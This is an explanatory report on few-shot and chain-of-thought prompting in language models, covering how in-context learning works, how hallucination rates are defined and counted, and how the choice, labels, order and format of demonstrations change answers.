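# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting in language models and the errors that come with them

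## Prompting with examples, prompting for reasoning, and how errors are counted

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are ways to get better answers from a large language model by changing only its input text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a handful of worked examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Both methods came out of research between 2020 and 2022 and brought large gains, but they also have characteristic errors. For example, reordering the examples can change the answer, and an early mistake in a neat calculation can carry through to the end.

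Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The starting text is the prompt. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token actually came next in a huge body of writing. This makes "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is", because so many texts put it there. It also makes some date likely after "was born on", even if the person's birthday appeared nowhere in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show how false statements can arise from error-free data. Each prediction depends on all the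 text before it, so worked examples and written-out steps can both change the answer that follows them.

### One problem, four prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces its method with two word problems. In one, a school cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the task is to find how many it has now. In the other, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The table shows four ways to put the apple problem to a model.

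| Type of prompt | Text before the apple problem | Text after it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | "The answer is" |
| Few-shot | The tennis-ball problem, then "The answer is 11." | None |
| Few-shot chain of thought | The tennis-ball problem, then "Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." | None |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | None | "Let's think step by step." |

The solved tennis-ball problem is a demonstration, and a real few-shot prompt usually has several. In the illustration by Wei and colleagues, the model wrongly answers 27 when the demonstration gives only the final answer. When the demonstration includes its steps, the model also works in steps, subtracting 20 from 23 and adding 6 to get 9.

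Zero-shot chain of thought needs no examples, but in its original form it needs two runs of the model. In the first, the model continues from "Let's think step by step" and writes its reasoning. For the second, the user adds that reasoning to the prompt, followed by a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and reads the number the model writes next.

### Where the methods came from

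Until 2020, the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, or further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how well a very large model could do without it. They typically gave OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its 2,048-token window would hold. They called picking up a task from the prompt alone "in-context learning". On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. The last figure was a record among systems that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned models. Demonstrations added only about seven points, so most of what GPT-3 needed for those questions was already in its weights.

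Results were much worse on multi-step arithmetic. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved 17.9% of the maths word problems in the GSM8K benchmark when its demonstrations gave only the answers. When Wei and colleagues wrote out the steps in eight demonstrations, it solved 56.9%, slightly above the previous best of 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier that checked its solutions.

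A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, ran all four kinds of prompt on a single model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On GSM8K it scored 10.4% zero-shot and 15.6% with eight plain demonstrations. With "Let's think step by step" and no demonstrations at all it scored 40.7%, and with eight worked solutions 48.7%. So five words of instruction did far more for this model than eight solved problems without steps. (They ran each few-shot setting only once, with the demonstrations in one fixed order.)

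Their results also show how much a score can depend on how researchers extract the answer. The scoring program took the first number it found, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 12.7% zero-shot with one closing cue and 54.3% with another. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the lower score is more likely due to output that did not fit the scoring method than to missing knowledge.

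The models described above are long obsolete, and developers have since built the chain of thought into training itself. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The basic method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many chains of thought, and the developers reward those that end in the right answer, adjusting the weights to make similar chains more likely. After enough training, the model writes a long chain without any demonstration or instruction. By January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini was solving 87.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition on which models without such training usually solved less than 30%. Because the reward is for the final answer, the steps themselves go unchecked, which matters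 for several of the errors discussed below.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the supplied sources do not support. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

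Those dates are false about the world. A statement can also fail against a document in the prompt, and here truth is no defence. In an example from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, the prompt contains a text that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place according to the text, and the model answers Paris. That is correct, and it is still a hallucination, because the answer is not grounded: the document in the prompt does not support it. (Some of the literature says "unfaithful" for this. The word has another use, for reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer, and the two problems are better kept apart.)

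Researchers disagree about where to draw the line for the first kind. Bang and colleagues judge a statement against the model's training data. If that data ended in September 2023, a model asked after the Paris Games might still name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. They would call this answer outdated but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They make the distinction because a model can avoid inventing facts by declining to answer, but needs new information to correct an outdated one. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia, and they asked about things they had made up so that the data could not cover them. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, also count contradictions of "external reality", which is closer to what users care about and easier to grade.

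In a plain reasoning error, the model uses the right information incorrectly. Wei and colleagues gave a smaller version of PaLM a problem about a 4-foot wire cut into 6-inch pieces. It multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces, where the right answer is 8. The model invented no facts, but it did the wrong calculation. The distinction is not always so clear. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, but it could equally be called a counting error. A rough test is whether looking something up would correct the answer. A document with the right date would correct the birthday, while the wire answer needs a different calculation.

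Inconsistency between runs is a separate problem. Software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person, at most one can be right, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. But a model can also repeat a popular misconception in every run. Always picking the most probable token, as Kojima and colleagues did in their experiments, removes the variation but doesn't make any answer more accurate.

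### Counting errors

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, a grader sorts a model's answers into right, wrong and declined. Declining, for example by writing "I don't know", is called abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines.

The hallucination rate has a smaller denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, leave out the questions that the model got right and ask how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *a* abstentions:

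- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- error rate = *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *a*)

(Their own formulas have a further class, for answers that are nearly right but not precise enough, such as 25 where the reference is 24.8. These count in the denominators only.)

If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines the other 40, its accuracy is 50% and its error rate is 10%. Of the 50 questions it did not get right, it answered 10, so its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 55 right has higher accuracy, but it also gives 45 wrong answers. Because it never declines, its hallucination rate is 45/45, or 100%.

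Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The table includes both these models and the invented pair. The hallucination rates for the real models are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, a score that Jackson and colleagues also use.

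| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented model | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Second invented model | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, with nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The hallucination rate also needs careful reading, because it measures how well a model holds back when it doesn't know the answer, not how often users see false answers. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last one has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declines every question has a rate of zero but is useless. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones does not fully solve this. Jackson and colleagues point out that, on such a score, a model that declined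 every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested.

The term "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, divides by all responses. By that count, two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, have hallucination rates of 30.0% and 58.7%, although both match the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Under the definition in *AA-Omniscience*, the same responses would give rates of about 49% and 96%. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, also use the term for the share of all answers that are wrong. Because a hallucination rate means little without its denominator, the rest of this report uses the one from *AA-Omniscience* unless the text gives another.

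The last measure is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not prevent falsehoods. A model that names birthdays at random, with a confidence of 1 in 365, is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. To avoid such errors, it would also have to decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3. With no penalty, as in plain accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right is worth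 making.

### Cause, reveal or reduce

These prompting methods can cause errors, reveal them, or reduce them. If a demonstration contains a false answer and the model copies it, the prompt caused the error. If an answer changes when two demonstrations are swapped, the model may have been unreliable on that question all along, and the prompt only revealed it. In the example of the cafeteria's apples, the method reduced errors. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the same model on the same questions with and without the method, as Kojima and colleagues did, and they have to count more than the right answers. A prompt that turned the first invented model into the second would add 5 points of accuracy but also 35 false statements.

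## How a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt

Demonstrations don't change a model's weights, so anything the model learns from them must come from the computation it runs on the prompt. Researchers have several accounts of that computation. Some describe parts inside the network and others describe what the network as a whole computes, so more than one can be right. The errors to expect depend mainly on whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only uses them to identify which known task the user wants. A model that learns from demonstrations can learn new rules, including wrong ones. If it only identifies known tasks, a few bad labels may do little harm, but it will fail on any task that was missing from its training.

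### Matching and copying

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information to each token from selected earlier tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the hidden state for "sat" records that it followed "cat". A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the final "cat" to that record and makes "sat" a more likely next token. In general, after [A][B] … [A], the pair predicts [B]. This works for any A and B,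 even random tokens that never appeared side by side in the training text.

Demonstrations seldom repeat each other word for word. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads can also match text that is only similar. If a prompt contains "dull film: negative" and ends in "tedious plot:", the two phrases could be similar enough for the model to predict "negative". Their evidence comes from tracking 34 transformers through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed in the same short period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of this ability.

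For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports only correlations between induction heads and in-context learning. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This is broader than few-shot learning because it includes gains unrelated to demonstrations, such as better predictions of names that have already appeared.

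*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. With all induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. So models of this size rely on induction heads to continue a pattern from the prompt, at least when the pattern is artificial.

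In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads arise in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so a head takes about four times as long to appear when the context length doubles.

### A code for the task

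Copying cannot explain how a model completes the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, early:" with "late", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. For tasks like this, researchers have found a compact representation of the task in the model's hidden states.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such a code a function vector. To build one, researchers run many prompts that demonstrate the same task, such as giving a word's opposite, and find the attention heads that most affect the answers. They average each head's output at the last token across these prompts, then add the averages. The sum is as long as a hidden state, so they can add it to the hidden state in a new prompt that has no demonstrations. If the model then gives opposites, the vector contains the information about the task that demonstrations would have supplied.

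The researchers describe the vectors as references to functions because they did more than make a fixed set of words more likely. The effect was strongest in the largest models they tested and nearly disappeared when they added the vector at a late layer, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task. In the same year, Hendel and colleagues extracted a simpler representation, the task vector, directly from the hidden state at the last token of a few-shot prompt.

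These experiments show that a model can represent a task in a form that researchers can transfer from one prompt to another. They do not establish whether the model forms this representation from the demonstrations or whether the demonstrations only activate one it learned in training.

### Training without changing the weights

A model could build a rule from scratch by gradient descent, the procedure that developers use in training. It changes a model's weights step by step in the direction that reduces its errors. A transformer can produce the effect of such a step inside its hidden states. Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the rule is to multiply by some number *w*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives

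*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. The same prediction comes out without computing *w* at all:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 6

In the second version, each demonstrated answer (2 and 4) counts in proportion to the product of its input and the new input. Attention heads compute similar weighted sums, so a layer of them can act like a training step without changing the model's weights.

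Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed this in small transformers trained on regression, which means fitting a formula to numbers, and never trained to predict text. The case is weaker for large language models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) objected in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the arguments had been largely theoretical.

### Choosing among known tasks

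Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace in-context learning to pretraining. Biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. A prompt might contain the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents don't jump from one person to the next like this, but each line still fits a biography, so the model answers "Polish".

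In this account, the probability of an answer is an average over all the tasks the model knows, with each task weighted by how probable the prompt makes it:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the weights. It is easiest to use with odds. The model starts with prior odds between two tasks, and each example multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the example is under one task than under the other:

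posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for example 1 × ratio for example 2 × …

Suppose a model labels film reviews, and before it sees any examples, the odds are 999 to 1 that "positive" and "negative" have their ordinary meanings rather than swapped ones. Suppose also that labels follow the rule in use 95% of the time. A glowing review marked "negative" is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the swapped rule, so each such example divides the odds of the ordinary meanings by 19.

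| Inverted examples | Odds, ordinary to inverted | Probability of the inverted task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 53 to 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.15 to 1 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.008 to 1 | 99% |

The switch is abrupt. After two examples the ordinary task is still the most likely, but after three the model would label the next glowing review "negative" with a probability of about 84%.

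By the same arithmetic, a model can assign a high probability to the wrong task. If a user who wants ordinary labels mislabels three examples by accident, the probability of the inverted task is still 87%. The calculation also treats the examples as independent. If all three errors came from one swapped column in a spreadsheet, they are hardly better evidence than a single error, and the probability should have risen only to 2%.

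A third possibility is that the true task is not on the list. Perhaps the labels record whether a film is suitable for children, and three violent films happened to get good reviews. The model divides all the probability between the two listed tasks, so more such examples increase the probability it assigns to the inverted one. A strong prior can also cause the opposite error. If a user wants inverted labels and gives one example, the model still assigns 98% probability to the ordinary task.

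Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a model of this kind makes the best possible prediction if three conditions hold. The model must have learned its training distribution exactly, and the right task must be among those it has learned. Each example must also provide more information about the task than is lost to the unnatural jumps between examples, so longer examples help.

They tested the theory on artificial text generated from five "concepts", using transformers with 29 to 115 million weights. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy rose from 60% for the smallest transformer to 85% for the largest. In-context learning failed when they trained a model on only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. The theory predicts both failures if models only choose among known tasks. However, *The Mystery of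 In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, covers work in which transformers matched a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on real language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations, each a yes-or-no question answered in character, for example as someone who believes that life has no meaning. As the demonstrations increased, the probability of an answer in character hardly moved at first, then rose steeply and levelled off, as in the table. A formula based on posterior odds predicted the model's probabilities in held-out settings with an average correlation of 0.98.

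This fit required each further example to count for less than the one before. If evidence in the film-review case grew only with the square root of the number of examples, the switch would come at the sixth example instead of the third. Adding a vector to the hidden states also shifted the curve, much as a change in the prior odds would. The close fit shows that the model behaves as if it were updating odds between two tasks, but other internal computations could produce the same curve.

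### What happens when the labels are wrong

To test whether models learn from demonstrations or only recognise a task, researchers can break the link between inputs and labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) did this by replacing the labels with random ones. It tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. On average, random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

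Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of most of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Demonstrations without labels were about as useful as no demonstrations.

Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how to lay out an answer. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time", in the strict sense of learning which label goes with which input. But random labels had some large effects that don't show up in the averages. On a dataset of financial news, they lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points.

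In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive ones were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They used 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test questions from each dataset, and graded the answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations should keep its accuracy, while one that follows them should fall below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models hardly changed.

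Researchers replaced the labels in the examples with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Large models lost little accuracy, so they must have learned from the examples what each label meant. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance only with 540 billion.

Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned about labels in training as they get larger. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, as a "small" model after it behaved like one, falling only to about chance when the labels were flipped. The sizes of text-davinci-002 and several other models are also not public. Training matters as well. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with all labels flipped, but the versions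 that Google further trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance, although they did better than the original PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar".

The two experiments give the model different evidence, which is why they seem to disagree about whether labels matter. In the film-review example, 16 random labels might include eight that fit the ordinary rule and eight that fit the inverted one. The eight factors of 19 in each direction cancel out, which leaves the odds at 999 to 1 for the ordinary rule. Sixteen flipped labels all favor the inverted rule. A model that weighs every label could therefore do well with random labels and still follow flipped ones.

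This does not explain all of Min and colleagues' results. When they made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations, and a model specially trained for in-context learning kept at least 92% of its gains from the demonstrations. Those models seem to have largely ignored the labels.

Kossen and colleagues repeated both experiments on open LLaMa and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They varied the number of demonstrations from none to as many as would fit, and recorded both accuracy and the probability of the right label. Random labels almost always hurt performance where the model had been better than guessing. For the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, random labels hurt performance on all nine tasks and cut the typical probability of the right label by about 40% on a set of film reviews.

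The earlier experiment could easily have missed such effects. A model whose confidence in the right label falls from 95% to 60% still picks that label, so its accuracy doesn't change, and the harm grew when prompts had more than the 16 demonstrations that Min and colleagues used. The Bayesian account can explain this too, if the model also considers a task in which labels are coin tosses. A run of eight right and eight wrong labels is about 590,000 times as probable under coin tosses as under either rule, so the model could eventually favor "no rule" even if it gave that a very low prior.

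Kossen and colleagues tested models on a task that none could have met in training. They took private messages between two members of their team and asked the models which of the two had written each one. Every model but one did better than chance. The models may well have known the general idea of telling writers apart, but they can only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

With flipped labels, even the smaller models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance, contrary to what Jerry Wei and colleagues had reported. However, they stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap stopped shrinking as demonstrations accumulated, whereas a simple Bayesian calculation would have closed it. Labels such as "A" and "B", for which the models had no prior preference, were easier to learn than flipped ones. The models therefore learned new rules from the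 prompt, but what they knew from training still had some influence on their answers.

### Building a map and using it

A model can also pick up a structure from the prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed common words on a grid, for example 16 words on a 4×4 grid. The prompt contains a random walk (a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the one before), followed by a few pairs of words that lie two steps apart in a fixed direction. The model has to complete a new pair without seeing the grid. The words are unrelated outside the prompt, so the model cannot get the answer from its training.

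In tests of four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, neighbouring words came to have similar hidden states, so the models had in effect built the map. Even so, the models completed only about 40% of the pairs on the 4×4 grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75% right, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

Four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the two Gemini models were nearly perfect.

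Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that worked examples of the whole exercise help a great deal. Each example had its own random walk, pairs and correct answer, with the fruit names in a new arrangement. They gave models up to 32 examples before the real question. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, which came from seven families. In the three models they studied most closely, it rose even when the examples used grids of a different shape.

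To find the reason, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the hidden states of two words whether the words are neighbours. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights, the probe recovered the map about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so the demonstrations had not improved the map. But a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, which shows that the demonstrations had changed how the hidden states encoded it.

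The researchers then compared the effect of erasing the part of the hidden states that held the map with the effect of erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more, and the difference was larger when the prompt had demonstrations. With demonstrations, the models therefore relied more on a map they had already built, though they still used it only partially.

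Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to a shortcut, in which the model avoids words already used in the question. On a 4×4 grid, two-step moves in one direction sort the 16 words into eight separate pairs. The question contains six complete pairs and the first word of a seventh, or 13 words in all. A model that avoids those words has a one-in-three chance of being right, against one in 16 for a random guess. With more demonstrations, models did pick one of the three remaining words more often, but they also chose correctly among the three more often than chance.

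Demonstrations also raised scores on three kinds of more realistic task: choosing actions on websites, making legal moves in the board game Othello, and solving ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out how one coloured grid turns into another. The puzzle results need care because the models solved so few puzzles outright that the researchers counted correct cells instead. By that measure, copying the input grid scores 51% on the first ARC-AGI set and 57% on the second.

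The clearest evidence that models used the map comes from three newer closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. Matsutani and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT and Qwen, set it to "low" for Gemini, and limited every reply to 16 tokens. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right. When the researchers shuffled the random walk in the question, which destroys the map but leaves the shortcut intact, the closed models did clearly worse, while the small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before.

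These closed models had little or no room to write out steps, but more room might not have helped. Lepori and colleagues tested the Gemini 2.5 models without demonstrations of this kind. When they removed the written reasoning, the larger model got worse, while the smaller one sometimes did much better.

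## How the choice, order and format of examples change the answer

The order of the demonstrations can greatly change GPT-3's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version with 2.7 billion weights two film reviews, one labelled negative and one positive, and then asked it to label new ones. It got 88.5% right when the negative review came first, but only 51.3%, hardly better than guessing, when the positive review did. Order would not matter if a model only updated the odds between tasks, because the same likelihood ratios give the same product in any order.

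### Biases towards particular labels

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases. One is majority label bias, the tendency to give the label that appears most often in the examples. With a single example, the model often just repeats its label. On DBPedia, a set of texts to sort into 14 topics, the small GPT-3 got 36.0% right with no examples and only 25.9% with one. The problem also occurs in models other than GPT-3. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of detecting Alzheimer's disease, most methods of choosing one example did much worse than using none. Schoch and Ji (2025) found in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example is used.

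Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt, and it can occur even when most of the examples have a different label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of the new reviews were positive.

The third bias, common token bias, comes from pretraining, not from the demonstrations. GPT-3 predicted label names more often if they were common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though both topics were equally frequent.

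Together, these biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive. Raising the probability required for a positive label from the usual 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%, because the model could already tell positive reviews from negative ones.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues estimated it without any, by measuring what the model answers when there is nothing to judge. (They called the method contextual calibration. It corrects a tilt towards certain labels, which is different from matching confidence to accuracy.) It has three steps:

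1. Keep the demonstrations, but put a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the question, and record the probability of each label.
2. For a real question, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
3. Choose the label with the largest result.

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it then rates a real review 58% positive and 42% negative. Without the correction, the answer is "positive". With it, the scores are

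positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

so the answer becomes "negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

The method raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 points. With four film reviews as demonstrations, the small version's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. The gains were small or absent where the model already did well, and they varied with the choice of meaningless input. In one test, accuracy was 69.1% with the word "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters, compared with 66.5% without the correction.

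The method assumes that an empty input should make every label equally likely. This suits a benchmark with equal numbers of each label, but if 95% of a company's messages are harmless, a tilt towards "harmless" may be correct. Later versions estimate the tilt from more realistic text. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes one that uses random words from the task's own texts and another, batch calibration, that was developed because the earlier methods gave inaccurate estimates. All of these methods need the model's label probabilities, and they are of little use for long written answers.

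### Order and format in models up to 2023

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. On film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Size helped on this task. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 10.7 points for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 points for the largest version. But when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest version still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. (To save money, they tested it on fewer orders.)

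An order's success with one model did not predict its success with another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, as expected from the biases described above. However, contextual calibration raised average accuracy but still left wide differences between orders, so bias toward one label cannot be the whole explanation.

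Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only the layout: capitalization, spaces, line breaks, and separators such as the colon in "Answer:". They wrote rules that generate layouts with the same meaning and sampled ten for each of 53 tasks. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more demonstrations and training to follow instructions did not remove the gap.

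The gap between the best and worst results grows with the number of layouts tried, so a test of ten layouts understates the full range. Most users will get a result between those extremes.

### How much sensitivity remains

Some of this apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and ignore what it would write. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, scored Gemma-2-9B this way with 12 prompt templates. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the written answers and judged whether they matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with the second model's judgments. Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on option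 probabilities, so their largest gaps probably overstate how much the models' answers changed.

Order still matters, but less than it did for the early models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most of them open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation that averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best of ten orders would typically beat the worst by about six points.

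Reordering the examples usually changed larger models' scores less. The standard deviation across orderings fell from 2.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 for the largest, but for Llama 3 it was higher with 8 billion weights (2.8) than with 1 billion (1.8). It was 2.3 for GPT-5 nano, the only closed model. Order mattered more for sorting news stories by topic (2.7) than for solving the maths word problems in GSM8K (1.4).

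Li and colleagues could usually find a nearly optimal order of examples by testing up to 128 orders on a separate set of labelled questions. However, this took about 250 labelled questions, and the best order for one maths benchmark was no better than a random order on another.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason why order now matters less on average. The attention heads that read the demonstrations are still biased toward later ones, but other heads offset this bias. Reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the model's average preference for the right answer, although that preference could still have risen or fallen in individual cases.

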